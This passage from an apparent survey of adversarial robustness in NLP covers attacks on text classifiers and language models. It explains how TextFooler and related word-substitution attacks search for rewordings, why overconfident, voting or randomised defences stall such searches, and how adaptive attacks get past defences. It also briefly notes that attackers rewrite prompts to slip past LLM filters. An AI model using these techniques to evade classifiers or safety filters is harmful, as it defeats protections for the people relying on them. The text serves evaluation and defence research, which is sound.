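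In the earlier film-review example, TextFooler started with "contrived" because deleting that word lowered the score for "negative" the most, and it chose "engineered" over "artificial" because "engineered" lowered the score more. Suppose the same classifier reported a score of 1.00 whenever it predicted "negative". Every deletion that left the label unchanged would have an importance of zero, and the two substitutes would appear equally ineffective. The attack could still happen to find a single substitution that flips the label, but the published example needed three. The final rewording would still fool this classifier, but the attack would have no changes in score to guide its search.

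### Counting votes instead of averaging scores

In TextDefender's main results, SAFER and RanMASK average the scores of a text's altered copies. Li, Xu and colleagues also tested versions in which each copy votes for a label. They ran these tests on AG News, against TextFooler with the same attack limits. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Ensemble | Clean, either method | After attack, scores averaged | After attack, votes counted |
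|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK-5% | 94.5 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK-90% | 91.7 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

With averaging, RanMASK-5% scores only 2.4 points higher than the undefended BERT's 19.1%, but with voting it scores 49.5 points higher. Voting would also move SAFER from joint fifth among the benchmark's eleven defences to first, 27 points ahead of FreeLB++.

Suppose a substitution lowers the score for the correct label from 0.95 to 0.70 in each of 100 copies. The average score falls by 0.25, so an attack that receives the average keeps the substitution. The vote stays at 100 to 0, so an attack that receives only the vote detects no change and leaves that word as it was unless another substitute does better. Li, Xu and colleagues explain that ensembles built from slightly altered copies tend to give nearly unanimous votes. This fits SAFER and RanMASK-5%, which hides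 only 5% of the words. RanMASK-90% hides most of the text, so its copies probably disagree more often. The vote can then shift gradually, which would explain why voting adds only 10 points there.

Li, Xu and colleagues still expect voting to be a useful defence in practice. They recommend averaged scores for comparisons because the literature had no effective attack on voting ensembles, so ranking them against models that reveal their scores could be unfair. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves open how robust the voting versions are. One way to measure this, which the benchmark does not include, would be to run the search on the averaged scores and then submit the resulting texts to the voting ensemble. Many of them would probably fool the ensemble, since the same model classifies the copies in both cases.

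Some of the gain from voting could also be a real improvement in robustness, because averaging and voting can assign different labels to the same text.

### The same labels with different confidence

Raina and colleagues ruled out that possibility by changing a model's confidence without changing any of its labels. They divided the raw scores by a temperature T at test time, using the same formula as high-temperature training. A temperature far below 1 pushes confidence towards 100%, while one far above 1 gives all labels almost equal probability. Neither changes which label has the highest score.

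Their main experiment used DeBERTa on the MR film reviews and four attacks with the TextAttack library's default settings. The ordinary model's confidence averaged 97.08% on unaltered reviews and 86.04% on adversarial examples, while the overconfident version's averaged 99.98% and 99.95%. Accuracy under TextFooler was 17.82% for the ordinary model and 54.35% for the overconfident version.

None of that gain is added robustness, because the two versions give every text the same label. Every adversarial example for one is therefore an adversarial example for the other, and their worst-case accuracies are identical. The same is true of the gain on AG News, where overconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79%.

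To remove the effect, Raina and colleagues chose a new temperature that best fitted the model's confidence to a set of labelled validation texts. They ran the attack on the rescaled model, then tested the resulting texts on the original one. The table gives accuracy on MR, in per cent, before and after this correction. DDi-AT is a training method related to PGD that had shown promise on images.

| Model | Average confidence, unaltered text | TextFooler: before, after | PWWS: before, after |
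|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08 | 17.82, 17.80 | 20.42, 20.46 |
| Ordinary, made overconfident at test time | 99.98 | 54.35, 17.82 | 59.29, 20.45 |
| Ordinary, trained with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 47.22, 18.79 | 53.03, 21.36 |
| DDi-AT | 99.97 | 56.54, 18.36 | 61.07, 23.08 |
| PGD | 97.56 | 19.92, 19.90 | 26.70, 26.74 |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 58.02, 17.73 | 64.45, 25.20 |

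The last four rows show that training can make a model overconfident unintentionally. Gradient normalisation scales every training update to the same length, whereas ordinary training leaves the length alone or shortens only the longest updates. DDi-AT uses gradient normalisation, and its average confidence falls back to about 97% without it. Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training, with no defence, appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler by 29 points, but only one point of that gain remained after rescaling.

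Rescaling can also change which settings look best. DDi-AT searches for harmful disturbances during training, and Raina and colleagues varied the number of steps in that search. Under the PWWS attack, accuracy before rescaling was 61.07% with three steps, 55.53% with five and 40.06% with seven. Rescaling reversed the order, with accuracies of 23.08%, 31.08% and 31.21% respectively, so a researcher who chose the number of steps using the original scores would have picked the least robust of the three models.

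However, adversarial training does not generally make models overconfident. Without gradient normalisation, rescaling changed the results of PGD, FreeLB, ASCC and adversarial data augmentation by no more than 0.2 points under any of the four attacks. The correction is therefore not a reason to doubt all earlier gains from these defences.

### How the search loses its way

To check that overconfidence disrupts the search itself, Raina and colleagues compared how an attack ranks the words of each review for the ordinary and the overconfident model. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical, averaged only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, and it varied widely between reviews.

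Rounding probably explains much of this. With two labels, a change of temperature should not alter TextFooler's ranking, because the deletion that lowers the score most at one temperature also lowers it most at any other. But a computer stores scores to a limited number of digits. In the film-review example, deleting "contrived" left a score of 0.60 and deleting "characters" left 0.94. At a temperature of 0.01, both scores would match 1 to more than fifteen decimal places. The computer would store both as exactly 1, so TextFooler could no longer use them to rank one word above the other.

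Underconfidence has a smaller effect. With confidence reduced to almost exactly 50%, accuracy rose from 17.82% to 20.98% under TextFooler and from 20.11% to 32.18% under DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack. Fitting the temperature to validation texts did not remove these gains. Raina and colleagues had to search directly for the temperature at which an attack lowered accuracy the most, which brought accuracy back down to 17.82% and 21.98%. Accuracy that stays high after one attempt at rescaling may therefore still be inflated. The direct search is much slower because it needs a new round of attacks for every temperature.

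A check that takes less work is to attack the ordinary model and submit the resulting texts to the defended one. For DDi-AT, accuracy on TextFooler texts made this way was 52.47%, compared with 56.54% when TextFooler attacked DDi-AT itself. Accuracy was also lower on the static texts with PWWS and DeepWordBug. A static score below the targeted one is a sign that the direct attack has stalled. The static test did not show how large the problem was, because accuracy fell much further, to 18.36%, after rescaling.

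Raina and colleagues' method needs the model's raw scores, so an attacker may not be able to use it on a service that returns only "100%". This is a real obstacle for someone running TextFooler from outside, but it does not protect the model against texts found in other ways. Researchers testing their own model have the raw scores, so they can measure the weakness even if a particular attacker would struggle to find it.

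The same problem may have inflated TTSO's scores in the 2025 benchmark. High-temperature training creates wide gaps between the model's raw scores. If the temperature returns to 1 for testing, those gaps lead to very high confidence, which stalls an attack. Wang and Lin instead credit TTSO with softening the model's predictions and so countering the illusion of robustness. But the softening applies while the high temperature is in use, and removing the high temperature could have the opposite effect. With BGE-M3 on SST-2, TextFooler used an average of 163 queries against TTSO and 91 against the undefended model. The higher count could come from a more robust model or from one whose outputs give the attack less information.

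### Classifiers that change between queries

Some defences add randomness each time they classify a text, so the same text can get a different score or label on the next query. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* tests two such defences, dynamic attention and dropout, on Amazon product reviews, using a large version of BERT. Attention determines how much each word influences the others. In every layer, dynamic attention blocks the influence of the words that receive the most attention. The number of blocked words is random, between 10% and 20% of the text's length. Dropout switches off 10% of the network's units at random.

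Dynamic attention did worse against a fresh attack than in the transfer test described earlier, in which about a third of the TextFooler texts succeeded. The fresh attack needed more queries than it did against the ordinary model, an average of 651 compared with 379, but it also flipped more of the texts, 52.90% compared with 47.53%.

The table sets these figures beside those for dropout and adds two tests with repeated submissions. All figures are percentages for TextFooler.

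| Test | Dynamic attention | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Texts flipped by a fresh attack | 52.90 | 45.18 |
| Of those flipped texts, share that fooled the model again when resubmitted | 24.80 | 26.30 |
| Of the texts made on the ordinary model, share that succeeded in one try | 33.48 | 46.56 |
| Of the texts made on the ordinary model, share that succeeded at least once in ten tries | 47.51 | 93.21 |

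When a model changes randomly between queries, a single attack run can make it look less or more robust than it is. TextFooler sends hundreds of queries, each to a slightly different model, and stops at the first error, so some of its successes are due to chance. Only about a quarter of the texts that flipped dynamic attention's label did so again when resubmitted, or about 13% of all the texts attacked. But randomness can also hide weaknesses. A score may fall because of the attack's substitution or only because the model changed. The attack can't distinguish the two, so it may keep useless substitutions and discard good ones.

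Repeated tries also raise an attacker's chance of success. A text with a 25% chance of fooling the model on each independent try has a 94% chance of fooling it at least once in ten. A spammer who can send a message ten times may need only one success. Dropout offers little protection in that case, since 93.21% of the texts made on the ordinary model eventually succeeded.

Dynamic attention resisted repeated tries much better. If each text had the same 33.48% chance of succeeding on every try, about 98% would have succeeded within ten tries, but only 47.51% did. Its responses must therefore be fairly consistent from one query to the next, with some texts succeeding often and others almost never. The gap between the two defences grows from 13 points after one try to 46 after ten.

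*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends repeating each step of an attack on a randomised model several times to get reliable estimates. For a word-substitution attack, this means querying the model repeatedly with each candidate text and averaging the scores. With ten repetitions, an attack of 651 queries would need about 6,500. The guide also suggests first fixing the random choices and attacking the resulting ordinary classifier. If the attack fails even then, the attack itself is probably faulty. After the search, researchers still need to run the final text many times, because a single label is weak evidence of how often the text would fool the model.

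### Attacks designed for one defence

Searching on averaged scores, rescaling confidence and repeating queries are simple adaptive attacks, which are attacks redesigned for the defence being tested. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats testing with adaptive attacks as the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because their designers tuned them on earlier models and they may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness.

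The guide assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and queries can't reveal it, as with random numbers drawn afresh for every text. The guide also recommends attacks that use only the predicted label. These attacks need many more queries, but because they ignore confidence, a defence is less likely to block them by accident. A label-only attack would be a natural test for a voting ensemble.

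Another recommendation is to attack a similar undefended model, then test the defended model on the examples that this substitute misclassifies with high confidence. An adaptive version of TextFooler could keep changing words within the same limits until the substitute was confident in the wrong label, instead of stopping as soon as the label flips. This would be a stronger test than the transfer check on DDi-AT.

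An evaluation that includes an adaptive attack can still be unsound. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences and reduced their accuracy substantially below the reported figures. In most cases, the defended model was no more robust than an undefended one.

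A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without considering how the new one differed. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. Attackers often only had to find and target the one or two components that a complicated defence depended on. The results show that authors can test their own defence with an adaptive attack and still miss its weakness. All thirteen defences limited the numerical size of a change to the input, as is usual for images, so it remains unclear how many text defences would fail.

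The dynamic attention study contains a possible example in its tests of two adaptive attacks based on TextFooler. The first accepted only rewordings that left the model's attention mostly on the same words, and the second accepted only those that spread attention more evenly. On the ordinary model, these conditions cut TextFooler's success rate from 47.53% to 29.46% for the first attack and 6.88% for the second. The texts that still succeeded transferred better to the defended model, with success rates of 37.47% and 55.21%, compared with 34.24% for unmodified TextFooler.

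Multiplying the rates for the two stages gives the share of all attacked texts that fooled the defended model. It was about 16% for plain TextFooler, 11% for the first adaptive attack and 4% for the second. The study concludes that dynamic attention remains effective against adaptive attacks, but both adaptive attacks did worse overall than plain TextFooler, which they were meant to improve on. As described, neither averaged the model's scores over repeated queries, which would have directly reduced the effect of the randomness.

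Adaptive attacks are also hard to reconcile with standardised benchmarks. TextDefender uses the same attacks and limits for every defence so that differences in score reflect the defences and not the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. If every defence faces its own attack, one may score lower than another because its attackers were more skilled or spent more time on it. Incentives are also a problem, because the people who know a defence best are usually its authors, who benefit if the attack fails.

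A benchmark can resolve part of the conflict by standardising what an attack may do to a text while leaving the search method open. Two defences can then face different search methods with the same test texts, similarity threshold and maximum share of changed words. Each score is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy over the same set of permitted rewordings, and a better search can only tighten it. The query limit is harder to fix in advance, because a limit set for ordinary greedy search could rule out the repeated queries needed against a randomised model and so give that defence an unfair advantage.

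Benchmarks can also automate the corrections for known problems. Fitting the temperature, as Raina and colleagues recommend, needs only the model's raw scores and some labelled texts. Benchmarks could also routinely average ensemble scores and repeat queries to randomised models. These steps would have caught the large false gains from overconfidence, but a new defence may disrupt the search in a way that none of them addresses, so someone still has to study each new defence and try to break it.

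Developers of defences for general-purpose language models face the same difficulty in 2026. A filter that blocks a fixed set of harmful prompts may fail once an attacker rewrites them to get past it.

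## Adversarial GLUE: a fixed test set checked by people

Testing every model on the same prepared texts has two advantages. A defence that hides its scores can stall an attack run during the test, but it can't interfere with a search that finished beforehand. People can also read the texts first and remove any whose correct label has changed. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark, AdvGLUE, that uses both advantages and is the best argument so far for static evaluation.

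GLUE is a collection of English tasks for comparing language models. AdvGLUE provides altered test texts for five of these tasks. In SST-2, a model classifies a film-review sentence as positive or negative, and in QQP it classifies whether two questions mean the same. In MNLI, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, while in RTE it classifies only whether the sentence follows. In QNLI, it classifies whether a sentence answers a question. Researchers train models on the ordinary GLUE data, then test them on 4,978 AdvGLUE texts.

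### Fourteen attacks and four filters

Five of the fourteen attack methods change words. They are TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, along with SememePSO, which takes its substitutes from a database of word meanings, and CompAttack, a white-box attack that mixes typos with other substitutions. Another five work on whole sentences. Three rewrite the syntax, and two add distractions, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The last four are collections of examples that people wrote or generated from templates, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying."

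The word-level and syntactic attacks started from GLUE's development sets, which are public and labelled. Most of these attacks need a victim model, and Wang and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They call these surrogate models because they stand in for the models the benchmark will later test. Each adversarial example then had to pass four filters.

1. It had to fool all three surrogates, whichever one the attack had used.
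2. If it came from a word-level attack, it could change at most 15% of the words. For syntactic attacks, the filter kept the examples most similar to their originals.
3. Five annotators labelled it, and at least four had to agree.
4. The label they agreed on had to be the original one.

To qualify as annotators, crowd workers had to label 20 unaltered texts with at least 85% accuracy. Of 100 candidates per task, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI.

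Wang and colleagues did not apply these filters to the distractions and human-written examples, which they considered valid by design or already checked. These examples make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test texts, or 35%. The test set was originally hidden, so researchers had to upload their models to a server for scoring. Only a development set of 738 texts was public.

### Where nine-tenths of the examples went

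On SST-2, the average success rate of the eight filtered attacks fell from 63.48% to 6.47%. According to the paper's appendix, most of the rejected examples never reached an annotator. The claim in the abstract that around 90% of adversarial examples change the original meaning or mislead human annotators is therefore wrong. The table gives the average over the five word-level attacks, as a percentage of all successful examples.

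| Task | Did not fool all three surrogates | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators agreed on another label | Kept | Kept, as share of those annotators saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 47 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 29 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 42 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 30 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 32 |

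On SST-2, the filters for low transfer and heavy editing removed about 78% of the examples, and human judgement removed 12%. Nobody knows how many of the 78% were valid. If an example keeps its meaning and fools only BERT, BERT has still made a real error, so the figure of 6.47% understates how often the attacks worked.

A rough correction is possible for the word-level attacks, whose average success rate on SST-2 fell from 68.8% to 6.8%. Of the examples that fooled all three surrogates, 27% passed the other filters. If the remaining examples had passed at the same rate, the attacks' valid success rate would have been about 19%. The true figure may be higher, because invalid examples are probably more common among those that transfer. A rewording that really changes a review from positive to negative will tend to "fool" every competent model.

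Annotators rejected 53% of the SST-2 examples they saw and 71% of the MNLI examples. They would have rejected some unaltered texts too. Individual qualified workers correctly labeled 89.2% of ordinary SST-2 sentences and 80.4% of ordinary MNLI pairs. If their errors were independent, five such workers would fail to produce at least four correct votes on about 9% of unaltered SST-2 sentences and 25% of unaltered MNLI pairs. The rewording therefore accounts for most of the rejections, and other human studies have also found many invalid examples.

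Typos preserved the label much better than synonyms did. On SST-2, annotators accepted 78% of the TextBugger examples they saw and 37% of the TextFooler examples. A reader can easily recover "bubble" from "bybble", whereas a near-synonym may express a different judgement. As a result, typos make up 933 of the 2,546 word-level test texts, compared with 431 for TextFooler. This gives a model that handles misspellings well an advantage on AdvGLUE.

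Even the surviving labels are open to dispute. Wang and colleagues found that a randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority 87% of the time on the filtered SST-2 examples. The four-vote rule guarantees about 80% agreement, so the result implies that all five annotators agreed on only about a third of the texts.

### Why a retrained BERT still scores poorly

Wang and colleagues retrained BERT and RoBERTa with new random seeds before testing them, so neither was identical to a surrogate model. In the reseeding experiment, a new seed alone raised static scores by 25 to 76 points. Yet the retrained BERT averaged 33.68% on AdvGLUE, compared with 85.76% on ordinary GLUE, and did worse than random guessing on all five tasks.

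Filtering for transfer helps to explain this. Suppose an attack on one model yields 1,000 adversarial examples. Half exploit a weakness that most models share, and each of these has a 90% chance of fooling any other model. The other half exploit a peculiarity of the victim, and each has a 10% chance. A reseeded copy would misclassify about 500 of the 1,000. Suppose a filter then keeps only the examples that also fool two further models. If the models err independently, about 405 of the first kind survive (500 × 0.9 × 0.9) and only 5 of the second. A reseeded copy would misclassify about 365 of these 410, or 89%. Changing the seed no longer helps much, because the filter has removed nearly all the examples that depended on the victim's peculiarities.

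Real examples do not divide so neatly, and two of the three surrogates were based on RoBERTa, so an example that fooled one was more likely to fool the other. AdvGLUE's results show that the filter weakened the seed effect without removing it. The original surrogates score zero on the filtered examples by construction. Across the five types of word-level attack and the syntactic attacks, the retrained BERT scored between 32% and 46%, and the retrained RoBERTa between 50% and 60%. Retraining RoBERTa therefore raised its score by at least 50 points on texts that had fooled the original.

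Text length also contributes to BERT's low score, since a new seed helps less on single sentences than on long reviews. In the reseeding experiment, the first reseeded BERT correctly classified 37% to 47% of TextFooler's unfiltered SST-2 examples, not far above the 33% that BERT scored on AdvGLUE's version of the task. AdvGLUE has no task with texts as long as an IMDB review, so its results can't show whether filtering for transfer would have kept BERT's score low on long reviews.

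### The 2021 ranking and its fairness

The table shows the 2021 results as percentages. All the models are the large versions except ALBERT, which is the extra-extra-large version. The last four rows show defences, with the base model in brackets. SMART penalises a model during training if small disturbances to its input change its prediction.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | AdvGLUE: SST-2 | AdvGLUE: MNLI (matched) | AdvGLUE: RTE |
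|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 33.03 | 28.72 | 40.46 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 58.59 | 14.62 | 23.03 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 58.52 | 50.78 | 45.39 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 60.56 | 48.43 | 62.83 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 66.83 | 51.83 | 73.03 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 57.89 | 58.36 | 78.95 |
| SMART (BERT) | 85.70 | 30.29 | 25.21 | 26.89 | 38.16 |
| SMART (RoBERTa) | 92.62 | 53.71 | 50.92 | 45.56 | 70.39 |
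| FreeLB (RoBERTa) | 92.28 | 50.47 | 61.69 | 31.59 | 62.17 |
| InfoBERT (RoBERTa) | 89.06 | 46.04 | 47.61 | 50.39 | 39.47 |

The filtered part of AdvGLUE contains only successful attacks, so DeBERTa's 60.86% can't be compared with an after-attack accuracy from TextDefender.

Comparisons between a defence and its own base model are fairer here than in an ordinary static test, because the test examples were not made by attacking the undefended model itself. The defences achieved little. SMART added 3.5 points to RoBERTa but took 3.4 from BERT, and FreeLB added 0.3. InfoBERT, whose lead author, Boxin Wang, also led AdvGLUE, scored 4.2 points below undefended RoBERTa.

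Comparing models with different pretrained bases is harder. Wang and colleagues cite an objection by Bowman and Dahl that a model could top such a ranking merely by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that careful filtering solves the problem, and note that ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa even though only RoBERTa was a surrogate.

ELECTRA's results only weakly support that reply. ELECTRA scores lower than RoBERTa only on MNLI and RTE, and slightly higher on the other three tasks. Its 23.03% on RTE, a task with two labels, is also far below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, although none of the attacks targeted ELECTRA. Something other than ordinary transfer may have lowered its score. Even if ELECTRA is fragile, relatives of the surrogates could still be at a disadvantage. T5 is less accurate than RoBERTa on GLUE but 6.6 points more accurate on AdvGLUE,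 either because it is more robust or because it has less in common with the surrogates. Distinguishing between these explanations would require new attacks on both models.

The human-written part raises the same problem. It includes 193 texts from ANLI, a collection whose writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds written against it, while most other models were near chance. On AdvGLUE's ANLI texts, BERT (13.47%) and RoBERTa (16.58%) have the lowest scores of the six undefended models, though T5 scored only slightly higher, at 17.10%.

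Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a diverse group of models to spread the disadvantage among them. AdvGLUE's three surrogates are only partly diverse, since RoBERTa is a variant of BERT. Phang and colleagues also found that filtering against a strong model tends to leave texts on which annotators disagree. A more diverse group would not fix this, but AdvGLUE's requirement of four matching votes does address it.

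### What a fixed set is good for

When a model fails on an AdvGLUE text that annotators have checked, that is good evidence of a real weakness. A high score is much weaker evidence of robustness, because nobody has searched for that model's own weaknesses.

The test also takes little compute, since it needs only one prediction for each of its 4,978 texts. Many attacks cannot be run on a commercial model that returns only an answer. CompAttack and T3, one of the syntactic attacks, need access to a model's internals, so a test of a closed model can include them only through ready-made examples.

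Human checking gives only limited support to the static protocol, because researchers could also afford to check a sample of the examples from a targeted evaluation in the same way and correct the scores for the invalid ones. Wang and colleagues paid SST-2 workers $0.40 per batch in the trial and twice as much in the main phase, where each batch had ten texts. If the doubled rate was also per batch, five labels for one text cost about 40 cents. At that rate, checking 200 new adversarial examples for each of twelve models would cost about $960.

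A fixed test set is most useful when a study needs identical texts. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) used AdvGLUE to compare successive versions of the same language models. A new attack on each version would produce different texts, so a change in score could come from the model or from chance variation in the attack. Using the same texts also lets researchers see which answers changed between versions.

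### Ageing and leakage

AdvGLUE's official ranking stops in July 2022, with a top score of 65.45%. A year later, *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without training them on the tasks. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 scored 78.18% and GPT-3.5 scored 67.37%. A prompt that warned of altered texts raised GPT-4's score only to 78.41%. DeBERTa, the best model of 2021, scores 61.0% when its results are averaged the same way. The official ranking contains no models from 2025 or 2026, and GPT-4's score is too old to indicate how they perform.

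An old adversarial example may become less effective because new models differ from the surrogates. GPT-4's results are consistent with this. It misclassified an average of 19.8% of texts with word-level changes, which were found by searching for the surrogates' mistakes, and 31.6% of texts with sentence-level changes, many of which involved no such search. Its error rate on the corresponding unaltered texts was 12.4%, so the word-level changes may have added only a few percentage points. A model unrelated to BERT can therefore do well on these texts and still have many weaknesses of its own.

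Scores can also rise because test examples leak into training data. The full test set, with detailed annotations, has been available on the AdvGLUE website since 25 January 2024, although older text there still describes it as hidden. The smaller development set has been public for longer, and TensorFlow's *adv glue* catalogue page gives a single command for downloading it. Web data collected after either release may include the texts and their labels, so any model trained on that data may have been trained on them.

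Hiding the test set gave incomplete protection against memorisation, because the unaltered originals came from GLUE's public development sets. A word-level example keeps at least 85% of the original words, so a language model that has memorised an original and its label might label the altered version correctly from memory rather than by interpreting the new wording. Researchers could measure this by applying the same attacks and filters to newly written sentences and checking whether the model's accuracy falls.

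Evaluators still use AdvGLUE despite these problems. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the standard benchmarks. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, runs 576 AdvGLUE prompts, which suggests that they come from the public development set of 738 texts and not the full test set. Scores on such a small sample are also imprecise. The development set has only 148 SST-2 sentences, so a score of 70% on them has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

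### AdvGLUE++: new victims without the human check

To update the test, *DecodingTrust* created AdvGLUE++ by attacking three open language models from 2023: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. It used five word-level attacks, four of them from AdvGLUE. Because these models answer in words, the attacks used the probability of each possible answer to guide the search. They produced about 42,000 adversarial examples, with a separate set for each model.

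The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent, with GPT-3.5's average for comparison. The averages also include a second MNLI test set.

| Test set | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | GPT-4 average | GPT-3.5 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 69.92 | 92.18 | 69.97 | 80.16 | 88.81 | 78.18 | 67.37 |
| AdvGLUE++ from Alpaca | 77.17 | 23.14 | 65.74 | 57.51 | 48.58 | 55.64 | 49.23 |
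| AdvGLUE++ from Vicuna | 84.56 | 68.76 | 47.43 | 76.40 | 45.32 | 58.99 | 50.42 |
| AdvGLUE++ from StableVicuna | 78.58 | 51.02 | 71.39 | 65.43 | 51.79 | 63.34 | 59.73 |

*DecodingTrust* concludes that both models remain vulnerable to strong attacks. The choice of victim models makes this plausible. Alpaca learned from GPT-3.5's output and Vicuna from conversations that users had shared, so these two may have some of the same weaknesses as OpenAI's models.

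But the account of how AdvGLUE++ was built mentions no human check, and annotators had rejected more than half of the word-level examples they saw for AdvGLUE. The QQP results look especially doubtful. On the Alpaca examples, GPT-4 scored 23.14% and GPT-3.5 scored 24.62%, down from 92.18% and 81.99% on AdvGLUE. QQP asks whether two questions mean the same, so replacing one word can easily change the correct answer. Two models of different ability both "failed" on about three-quarters of these texts, which suggests that many of the labels may be wrong. On SST-2, by contrast, GPT-4 did better on all three new sets than on AdvGLUE. Without annotators, we can't tell how much of the drop in the averages comes from harder texts and how much from wrong labels.

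Wrong labels can also mislead studies that compare two versions of one model. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to test compressed language models, measuring how far accuracy falls between the original and altered texts. Suppose a rewording has changed the correct answer but the label has stayed the same. A model that classifies both texts correctly is marked wrong on the second, which counts as a loss of robustness. If compression damages the model so that it gives the old answer for both texts, it is marked right on both and seems more robust than before.

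## TextFooler with stricter limits on rewording

AdvGLUE's annotators removed invalid rewordings after the attacks produced them. Stricter limits on an attack can reduce how many it produces, but they also change its success rate. In 2020, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method and tightened only its constraints, and its success rate against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20%.

### Four kinds of constraint

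Earlier attacks had used different definitions of a successful adversarial example. To make the attacks comparable, Morris and colleagues sorted the constraints on such examples into four kinds and illustrated each with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Constraint | Requirement | Altered line that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text means the same as the original | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
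| Grammar | The changes add no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | The text shares most of its characters with the original | A version full of misspellings such as "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect any alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

TextFooler is designed to satisfy all four but often fails. In one film review, it turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". In others, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick", and "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction".

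Not every attacker needs to meet all four constraints. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker has to keep the grammar correct, but someone sharing an illegal PDF can leave obvious alterations because the readers know about them and don't mind. A rewording can also change the correct label while preserving the meaning, as when "why" is replaced with "wherefore" in a task that distinguishes modern from Early Modern English.

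### How people rated the rewordings

Morris and colleagues had crowd workers rate successful examples from TextFooler and from an older genetic-algorithm attack by Alzantot and colleagues (2018). For each combination of attack and data set, they took 100 examples and asked ten workers per example whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

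Jin and colleagues reported a much better result for TextFooler on MR, an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. They asked two judges whether each pair of sentences was similar. Morris and colleagues object that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. The wording of the question may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies also used different judges and victim models. The crowd workers also disagreed often, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer on average.

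The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as a plural word after "a" or "an", which rose from 20 to 294 cases across 3,115 examples. In a separate test, workers judged whether MR sentences were real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

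### The same search with new thresholds

To reset the word-similarity threshold, Morris and colleagues showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. They give TextFooler's threshold as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues state 0.7.

They then generated rewordings at five sentence-similarity thresholds and chose 0.98, where workers on average agreed that the meaning was intact. This threshold uses a BERT-based sentence encoder, so it is not directly comparable to TextDefender's 0.84, which uses the Universal Sentence Encoder. Finally, they used LanguageTool to reject any substitution that added a grammatical error. They named the resulting attack TFAdjusted.

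The table compares TextFooler and TFAdjusted as attacks on BERT. In SNLI, as in MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Workers did not rate examples from either data set.

| Data set | Meaning rating: TextFooler, TFAdjusted | Attack success (%): TextFooler, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0, 13.9 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2, 5.3 |
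| MR | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6, 10.6 |
| SNLI | – | 94.5, 7.2 |
| MNLI | – | 95.1, 14.8 |

TextFooler's success rates for the three sets of reviews match those calculated from the accuracies in Jin and colleagues' paper (on MR, 1 − 11.5 / 86.0 = 86.6%), so they probably come from the original experiment. A new run on MR gave 91.1%, which would make the fall in success rate slightly larger.

Most of the fall in the attack's success rate comes from the word-similarity threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed that constraint alone, the success rate on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence-similarity threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. On IMDB, the attack without the word threshold succeeded 87.1% of the time, about as often as ordinary TextFooler, probably because replacing a few words hardly changes the vector of a long review, even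 if the replacements are poor.

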